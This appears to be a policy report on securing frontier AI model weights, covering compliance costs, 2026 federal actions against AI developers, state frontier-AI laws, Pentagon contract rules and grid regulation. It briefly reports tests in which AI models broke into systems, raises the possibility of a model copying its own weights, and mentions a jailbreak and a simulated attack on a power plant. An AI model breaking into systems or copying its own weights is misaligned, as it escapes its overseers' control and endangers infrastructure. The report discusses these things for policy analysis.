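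TSA could not put a value on the attacks its rule would prevent, so it calculated how many the rule would have to prevent to pay for itself. For pipelines, avoiding one $2 billion disruption every 24 years would be enough, and TSA assumed that a widespread shutdown could cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day. This doesn't show that the rule would prevent any attacks, but it is a reasonable method when attacks are rare, and it could be applied to AI. If a security rule made six AI developers each spend an extra $100 million a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one theft every 20 years that would have done $12 billion of harm.

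### Do AI developers find it harder to pay?

The case for this rests on competition. A utility's customers cannot easily leave when an $11.50 charge appears on their bills, and its lenders know this, so it can borrow cheaply for equipment. An AI developer has no regulator guaranteeing a return on what it spends, and its customers can move to a competitor, perhaps a foreign one that the rule doesn't reach, or run a model whose weights are free to download.

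A mandate that covers every American frontier developer keeps any of them from gaining an advantage over the others by spending less on security. The White House made this argument for infrastructure in 2023, and TSA made it for its own rule. The argument holds among the companies a rule covers, but companies outside the rule can still gain an advantage by spending less. How much that matters depends on the size of the cost, since a customer is unlikely to switch over a 1 per cent price difference.

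For the largest developers, the cost would probably be small. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion during 2025. Few public figures exist on what developers spend on security, and Mitch and colleagues rank the burden of their four approaches without estimating what any of them would cost. As a rough comparison, Dominion's $91 million a year would be less than half a per cent of $20 billion, and ten times as much would be less than 5 per cent. Defending against the most capable states might cost more than that, and a company with large revenue can still lose money because of its computing costs. But a company of that size would find it hard to argue that it could not afford the basic controls.

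A developer also has its own reasons to protect its weights, so the mandate costs it only the difference between what the rule requires and what it would have spent anyway. Michigan's utility regulator argued similarly about Order 893 that the losses from an attack already gave utilities a much stronger incentive than a higher return would. But this argument omits the harm a theft does to other people, which is the usual reason for a mandate.

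AI developers have advantages that utilities lack. A developer can raise its prices immediately, without filing a rate case or waiting two years, and no regulator reviews whether its spending was prudent. It can also sell shares to fund work that may not bring in revenue for a long time. A utility's advantage is that it will almost certainly recover its costs eventually. That certainty matters a lot to a company with thin margins but much less to one that investors are eager to fund. The claim that utilities absorb mandates more easily is therefore probably true for small and mid-sized AI developers but weak for the leading ones.

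### Substitutes for a regulated rate

The government could pay some of the cost, most simply as a customer. One approach in Mitch and colleagues would authorise developers to sell to federal agencies if they met security standards that rose with the sensitivity of the work. A developer could build the cost into its price, as defence contractors do. But only companies that want federal business would take part, and stricter standards would lead more of them to decide it was not worth it. The government's contribution would also depend on how much agencies buy, which has little to do with how dangerous a theft of the company's weights would be.

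A tax credit would reach developers that sell nothing to the government. At a rate of 25 per cent, a company that spent $100 million on security would owe $25 million less in tax. A company without taxable profit would get nothing that year unless Congress made the credit refundable, meaning the Treasury pays out the difference. Refundability matters most for young companies, which are the most likely to need the help. Congress would also have to define security spending tightly, because companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary computing costs as security. FERC faced this problem in Order 893 and limited the reward to new spending, so a utility could not claim for the basic training it already gave its staff every year.

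The government can also provide services that a company cannot buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing and personnel vetting, even without a mandate. Vetting looks especially cheap. TSA sought comment on background checks that would have added about $13 million, or 0.6 per cent, to the discounted cost of its rule over ten years. These checks are much shallower than a security clearance, so vetting people with access to model weights would cost more per person, but far fewer people would need it. Developers would still need money for their own engineers and hardware, which probably account for most of the expense.

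Faster grid connections for developers' data centres could compensate them for the cost of meeting security standards, though this trade raises separate questions that belong in the discussion of grid rules.

Order 893 is a warning for all of these. FERC offered a modest reward with a complicated application, and no one applied for at least the first year. A reward meant to persuade companies to do more has to be worth the trouble of claiming. A payment that accompanies a mandate only has to make the burden fairer, because the company must do the work anyway. Order 893 could not serve that purpose, since FERC excluded everything the law already required.

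### Smaller developers

The cost objection is strongest for small companies, because much of the cost of security is fixed. TSA estimated that its rule would cost a pipeline owner $484,848 in the most expensive year, plus $659 for each employee. A company with 50 employees would pay about $518,000, or more than $10,000 per employee. A company with 1,000 employees would pay about $1.1 million, or a little over $1,100 per employee.

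TSA's analysis leaves it unclear how many small firms the rule would hurt. In one passage, the rule would cost more than 1 per cent of revenue for 26 of 103 small companies, 17 of them freight railroads and nine pipeline operators. In another, the count is 11 of 79, all of them railroads, two of which would pay more than 10 per cent. Both counts suggest that most small companies could manage the cost and a few would have serious trouble.

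The same calculation gives worse results for AI developers. If the duty costs $100 million a year whatever the size of the company, it takes 0.5 per cent of revenue from a developer with $20 billion in revenue, 5 per cent at $2 billion and 50 per cent at $200 million. The smallest of these developers would have to stop training covered models or sell itself to a larger company. The largest developers might then have less reason to oppose the rule than they claim, since it would protect them from new competitors.

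Exempting small companies could leave the most attractive target unprotected, because a thief cares about what the model can do, whatever its developer's revenue. TSA chose pipeline and railroad companies by the volume of goods or passengers they carry so that its rules would cover small operators with a critical role. The training tiers that Mitch and colleagues propose follow the same logic. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has probably spent tens of millions of dollars on computing, so it is not a small business in the ordinary sense.

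The middle tier is more of a problem because it starts at 10^23 operations, which a start-up can now afford, and would require every named control. Computing gets cheaper each year, so the threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies unless the regulator raises it. Mitch and colleagues make proportionality one of their two principles for designing a regime, meaning that the requirements should match a company's risk and its capacity to meet them. For the middle tier, this points to a short list of cheap controls and more time to adopt them.

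Small developers could also share the cost. TSA expected its rule to encourage companies to pool resources on common problems, and AI developers could do this by renting space in a secure facility that a cloud company runs and an inspector has already approved. Each developer would pay for a share of the guards, monitoring staff and specialised hardware, and would need to secure only its own staff and code. But a single break-in could expose the weights of several companies, so the shared facility would need stronger protection than any one tenant would need alone.

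## Federal powers already used on AI developers

The government needs legal power to impose a security duty, and Congress has not passed a statute on the security of AI models. In 2026 the executive branch still took action on AI developers, sometimes under older statutes and sometimes by request. Its actions ranged from a voluntary testing scheme to an order that took two leading models offline.

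### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme, which works as follows:

1. The agencies build classified tests of how capable a model is at hacking and other cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
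3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order calls the framework voluntary, and under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part without breaking the law.

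The order's opening section makes it federal policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section requires developers to guard their model weights. The order's only terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the access that the government receives, not to the weights on the developer's own servers.

The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

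The tests are classified too, so developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. Some secrecy is probably justified, because attackers could learn from published hacking tests what the government worries about. The Federation proposes keeping the tests classified but having federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments.

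### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from wide release because of the model's hacking ability, then released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, on 9 June. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop exporting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 anywhere, or giving any foreign national access to them, without a licence. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

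The order applied to people inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, known as a deemed export, even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic's foreign-national employees therefore lost access too. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to switch off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Its other models stayed available.

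Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of the cause. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that mainly involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the technique had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported the administration's account, which was that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had not responded seriously. Both accounts concern customers misusing a model, not theft of its weights.

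A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it. If so, cooperating voluntarily did little to protect the company from a mandatory order three days after launch.

### The legal basis and the reversal

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows Commerce to control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, said they believed the order was an is-informed letter. Commerce uses such letters to tell one company that a named export now needs a licence.

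Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies, usually to restrict sales to particular customers in China. It describes the breadth of the June letter, which applied to every foreign national in the world, as unprecedented.

The legal basis was open to doubt. Export control experts told Reuters that customers normally use an AI model over the internet, and that the regulations do not control remote access. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence pointed to military intelligence use, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities.

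Courts had little chance to rule because Anthropic complied and negotiated. Suing would have been difficult anyway, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, having decided that Anthropic now had appropriate safeguards. The company had also committed to work with the government on protocols and standards. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concern.

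The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The public therefore never learned the criteria for placing a model under the controls or releasing it from them.

### The September accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an AI accord with the White House that contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December.

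By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

None of these milestones concerns the theft of weights. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". They respond to tests in 2026 in which several developers' models broke into systems. Such controls might also catch a model that tried to copy its own weights, but they would probably do little to stop a spy with an employee's password.

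The pledges are voluntary. The White House announced no penalty for a company that misses a date and no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which worked badly under the payment card rules. But once a company has an outside auditor and a board committee reviewing compliance under the accord, a later mandate could add the protection of model weights to their work fairly cheaply.

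### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics from different political camps say that the government now licenses AI models in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order was really an involuntary preapproval scheme. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) similarly argued that, although no single step created a licensing regime, the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it.

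The best evidence for this view is OpenAI's behaviour. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, saying it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI cited no legal order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

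The counterargument is that only Congress can create a licence requirement. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, notes that the June order cites no statute and argues that the courts would quickly block any attempt to make the process mandatory without a statute. Lutnick's restrictions ended within three weeks, which suggests they were more a one-off intervention than a permanent system.

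The reply is right about the executive order but leaves out the export statute. The administration did not need to make the order mandatory, because Commerce could already threaten a company with criminal penalties under that statute. Anthropic had to obey the June letter the same evening, whether or not a court would eventually have struck it down. A developer planning a release has to consider the risk of a similar letter, and in this sense the critics are right that the framework is less voluntary than its text suggests.

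But the arrangement lacks most of what makes a licensing regime useful. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor can read the rules, apply for a licence and contest a refusal, while an AI developer in 2026 faced an unpublished framework and classified tests and could not find out what would satisfy the official in charge. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy". The secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

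For preventing weight theft, what officials review matters more than whether the process is called "licensing." The classified tests measure what a model can do, so a developer could complete the whole process while keeping its weights on a poorly protected server.

### What the courts have said

In 2026, judges ruled on federal action against an AI developer in a different dispute, over military contracts. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

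At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree to provide its services without the restrictions. If it did not, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or might compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company. The formal supply-chain designation followed on 3 March.

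Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before punishing it.

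Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the first statute, which Congress passed in 2010. It allows the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them, but not to bar a company from other agencies or make contractors drop it in unrelated work. Lin doubted that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and officials kept discussing its Mythos model with the company afterwards.

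The challenge to the designation under the second statute, from 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case, saying it would not lightly override the department's judgement during an active military conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

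The judges disagreed about whether a supplier has to mean harm. The 2018 definition covers anyone who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read "manipulate" to mean operate or control, so the company's motive did not matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deliberate and deceptive subversion, and that a contractor openly enforcing its contract fell outside the definition. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turned a protection against foreign spying into a way to pressure contractors.

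By December neither decision was final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling remained in effect.

If the D.C. Circuit's reading survives, a future official might try to exclude a developer for careless security, since it would not matter whether the developer meant harm. This would stretch the statute, whose definition is about someone interfering with the systems the government uses. A thief who copies a developer's weights does not change how the government's copy of the model works. Judges also have particular reason to defer to the military when it chooses its own suppliers, and they might well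 defer less if the government told a company how to run its laboratory.

### Stopping a transaction or securing a laboratory

| Action | What the government could do | How binding it was in 2026 | Effect on the security of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Test a model before release if the developer agrees | Not binding on developers | Protects only the access that the government receives |
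| Export-control letter | Require a licence for exports and for access by foreign nationals | Binding, with criminal and civil penalties | Could restrict where weights go and which staff see them |
| September accord | Set dates and publicise them | Not binding | None among the announced milestones |
| Supply-chain designation | Exclude a company from sensitive federal purchases | Binding on agencies and contractors; courts split | None |
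| Defense Production Act | Compel a company to supply its services | Threatened against Anthropic | None |

Each of the binding powers applies to a transaction, such as an export or a federal contract. Congress did not write any of them to set security standards inside a company, so none includes requirements for storing model weights, inspectors to check compliance, or a scale of fines for weak protection. TSA could tell pipeline companies how to protect their control systems because a statute made it responsible for transportation security.

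The export power comes closest to addressing the problem. Commerce would have a stronger legal case for requiring a licence to send weights to a data centre abroad than to sell access to a model, because sending weights is much more like an ordinary export. It could attach security conditions to the licence. But a developer that kept its weights in the United States and let only American staff handle them would never need to apply. A ban on access by foreign staff is also a crude protection against spies, because it excludes trustworthy engineers and does nothing about an American who takes a bribe.

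The federal government has used the Defense Production Act to ask AI developers about their security. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to use the act to make developers of the most powerful models report, among other things, how they protected their weights. The reports would have shown the government which developers had weak security, but would not have required them to improve it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes.

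Stopping a transaction can leave the risk of weight theft unchanged. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers lost access, including people who used the models to find and repair software flaws, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. A thief who could have copied them on 11 June could have copied them just as easily on 13 June.

The government can still use these powers as leverage, as the 26 June letter shows. Lutnick relaxed the controls after Anthropic had improved its safeguards and promised to work on standards. An official could demand better protection of weights in the same way, or write it into a federal contract. But these bargains are usually private and cover one company at a time. Once the government lifts its restriction, it has no inspector to check that the company keeps its promise and no power to fine it for breaking it, so its main remedy is to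 shut the model off again.

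## State laws, government contracts and grid rules that reach AI developers

Some state laws, defence contracts and electricity rules apply more directly to the servers where AI developers keep their weights than the federal powers that officials used in 2026. Most of these laws, contracts and rules were written for other purposes, and none yet sets a minimum level of protection against theft.

### One clause in three state laws

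California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, and all three use the same wording on securing model weights. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires such a company to publish a "frontier AI framework" on how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity, and in particular how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

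The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), repeats California's clause but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows California's version.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
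|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, then amended | July 2026 |
| Framework required from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |

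The clause covers tampering and copying, whether by insiders or hackers, but none of the laws defines "unreleased". A company that sells access to a model over the internet has released it in one sense, though the weights have never left its servers. A developer's lawyer could argue that the clause stops applying on launch day, which would exclude the servers that handle customer requests, the hardest ones to protect.

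Only California's attorney general can sue for these penalties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.005 per cent for a company with $20 billion. The revenue threshold also excludes a company with a very capable model but few customers. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state might then need another law.

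### Publishing a plan or having safeguards

Some readers think these laws already require protection against theft. Nee wrote in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (September 2026) that Illinois requires developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* said the RAISE Act makes companies write and follow plans that cover cybersecurity "to prevent model theft".

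In all three states, the company decides what its framework contains. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the document, so it needs some security practices and has to follow them, but no official can reject the practices as too weak. In Illinois, registration and incident reporting start in 2027, and the duty to have a framework starts a year later.

Suppose a developer's framework promises only to require two-factor authentication and to review access records every three months. If the company does both, it complies, even if a moderately skilled thief could copy its weights. If it skips a review, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A rival that promised to withstand government-backed hackers and fell slightly short could owe the same amount, even though its security was stronger. The laws therefore give cautious developers a reason to promise little.

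Customers and journalists can read the frameworks, and companies may not make materially false statements about following them. But a company may redact anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, which could reasonably include most of what an outsider would need to judge how well it protects its model weights.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. The argument for transparency is persuasive for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, but less so for basic security controls, which NIST, CISA and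 NERC wrote down years ago.

The laws also give states little information about theft. A theft of model weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it without causing such harm, the developer would not have to tell the state. British operators similarly need not report espionage that does not disrupt their service.

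Earlier versions of the New York and California laws were stricter. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted unauthorised access to weights as an incident in itself, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the later amendment also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. In California, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

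New York could still strengthen its requirements somewhat without a new statute. The RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, and lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements. The office could plausibly require developers to report every theft of weights. The department also has relevant experience, because its cybersecurity rules for financial companies were the only intervention of the four in Grindal's study that seemed to reduce breaches. But the new power mostly concerns information, so a rule requiring specific security controls would probably exceed it.

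### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's section on frameworks, describes any material departures and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

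The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company can require it to read them on site and forbid notes. These terms are better than those for the payment card scanners, but the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The law requires expertise in the safety of frontier models and does not mention security, so an auditor who is well qualified to judge tests for dangerous abilities could lack the skills to judge a network.

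A company could fail the audit for ignoring its published security plan, but not for publishing a poor one.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) describes a continuing dispute over who should regulate AI.

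The president's order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site, reported that observers widely expected legal challenges but that the RAISE Act would take effect unless a court invalidated it. If Congress passes its own statute, the effect on state laws will depend largely on its wording, since some federal bills would keep stronger state laws.

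The three states anticipated a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Illinois lets a company comply by following a federal regime that the state has designated as equivalent, if that regime includes independent audits.

The industry can accept the state laws for now. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the near-identical laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, which the company calls "reverse federalism". Developers can easily endorse laws that match what they would probably do anyway. If Congress overrode the states without replacing their laws, the country would lose one of its few binding texts on the security of model weights, although the states have not set a security standard.

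### Selling to the Pentagon

Congress went further in the defence authorisation act it passed in December 2025. Section 1513, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) reproduces, tells the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of physical and computer security standards for the AI that the department buys, and then to make contractors follow it. It works as follows:

1. The framework must cover insider threats, supply chains, tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems, among other risks.
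2. The strictness must be in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy.
3. For the most capable systems, the strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence and classified military work.
4. The Secretary must change the department's procurement rules, or do something equivalent, so that the requirements bind contractors.

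Section 1513 protects the model weights of any system the department acquires, along with its source code, training data and the details of how the company built it. This protection extends to the developer's own servers, while Executive Order 14409 protects only the government's access to a model. Section 1513 also directly targets theft, and its top tier would be far more demanding than anything in the state laws.

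The department has been slow to use it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* notes that Congress set no deadline for putting the framework into effect. The only date in the section was 16 June 2026, when a progress report to Congress was due, and the department does not appear to have published a framework by early December. Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the security benefit against the harm of slowing AI development, which an unwilling department could use to justify light requirements.

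Section 1513 also relies on a troubled programme. Congress asked the department to build on its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), through which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information. A Department of War memo (2026) cites a 13 July order that suspended the programme's next phase, which would have extended outside assessments to many more contractors. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* listed companies' difficulty in meeting existing standards among the likely reasons. In September, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that officials were still reading contractors' comments. The department announced CMMC in 2019 and began writing it into contracts only in November 2025, so an AI extension could easily take years too.

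Section 1513 sets no fine. The usual sanction for breaching a security clause is losing the contract, and a contractor that knowingly and falsely claims compliance can be sued for three times the government's loss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* supports the section as a market incentive for vendors to guard against model theft.

The incentive works only on companies that sell to the Pentagon, and only for the models they sell. A developer's newest model, still in testing, would not be covered until the department acquired it, though it might be the model a spy most wants. A company can also stop selling to the Pentagon, or the department can exclude it. While the D.C. Circuit's September ruling stands, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from sensitive purchases as a supply-chain risk, and a company with no defence contract has no obligations under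 section 1513. Treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk therefore weakened the department's means of making the company secure its weights.

Other contract measures are less demanding. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes an October bill that would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors but only voluntary guidance. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, would count the theft of weights from companies that provide frontier models to DOD as an incident, even if no one is hurt. For civilian agencies, Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on 1 October that the General Services Administration had issued AI purchasing terms that officials could use immediately, ahead of a formal rule. Agencies can therefore change purchasing terms much faster than regulations.

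### Registering data centres with NERC

AI developers are also becoming subject to the grid's regulators, because of the electricity they use. On 1 April 2026 NERC published draft criteria that would make large data centres register with it, relying on its existing authority over "users" of the bulk-power system. According to the law firm Steptoe, the criteria cover sites that:

- connect to the grid at 60 kilovolts or more
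- have at least 20 megawatts of connected load at a single point
- host at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment

NERC is worried about sudden changes in demand. Tens of thousands of chips work in step during model training, and when they pause together, a site's demand can fall by 300 megawatts in moments. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) describes a 2024 incident in Virginia in which a power line fault caused a voltage spike and dozens of data centres switched to backup power, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid almost at once. The grid coped, but NERC fears that a cluster of larger sites doing the same could cause cascading blackouts.

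The standards that follow will probably concern electrical behaviour. A NERC working group has recommended that data centres coordinate with grid operators in real time, follow their instructions, train staff to do so, limit how fast their demand changes and stay connected through brief disturbances. Steptoe calculates that a data centre could face a $17.5 million penalty under FERC's guidelines for breaking a standard meant to prevent an event like the one in Virginia. That is much larger than any penalty in the state AI laws, although a good compliance programme could reduce it by half or more.

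Utilities want data centres to meet requirements like those for power plants. The Data Center Coalition, which represents the largest AI companies and data-centre builders, declined to tell Behr whether it supported mandatory standards, but asked NERC to base any requirements on complete evidence. Nvidia says its newer chip systems already smooth out swings in power demand.

NERC has promised to file the criteria and the first standards with FERC by 31 December 2026, and data centres might have to comply from about 2028. The drafters left computer and physical security out of the first phase. The Texas grid operator suggested adding them in a later phase, but the drafters did not commit to a date.

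Even a full set of security standards would protect the grid from the data centre but do little to protect the model weights inside it. NERC grades systems by their impact on the grid, so the standards would focus on those that control cooling, backup generators and the scheduling of large computing jobs. A storage server holding a finished model would hardly count. The size thresholds also suit weights badly, because a few servers drawing tens of kilowatts can run a model with a trillion weights. A thief's best target might therefore be a small office cluster that never has to register.

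The rules would have some indirect benefit. If they made the company separate its cooling systems from its computing network, an intruder who got in through a cooling contractor's account would find it harder to reach the computing network. Guards and access checks at the building would also help prevent someone from carrying out a drive.

### Faster connection in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank in Washington, wants regulators to offer data centres faster grid connections in return for security measures. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years. In February 2026 the Virginia utility Dominion had requests for about 70 gigawatts of new large loads, nearly three times the highest demand it has ever served. In October 2025 FERC asked for comments on changes including a faster route for "curtailable" sites, which agree to cut their use when the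 grid is short of power. FERC promised a decision by the end of June 2026, and the institute made its proposal before then.

Under the proposal, a data centre could use the faster route only if it first secured the systems that affect the grid. The conditions include:

- an inventory of those systems and the network paths to them
- separation between office computers, AI computing and the building's controls
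- a second proof of identity for suppliers and remote users, with records of their access
- prompt patching, and controls on changes to the software that manages power use
- prompt notice to the grid operator of any cyber incident that could affect demand
- a check by an outside assessor before the site switches on, and regularly afterwards

The conditions would apply at least a year before NERC's standards. The institute also wants FERC to order NERC to write permanent security standards for data centres on its current timetable.

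The offer is more attractive than the one in FERC's Order 893, because an AI company could gain a great deal from getting a large site running a year early. The institute also has fairly strong evidence that the danger is growing. In May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model completed a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it.

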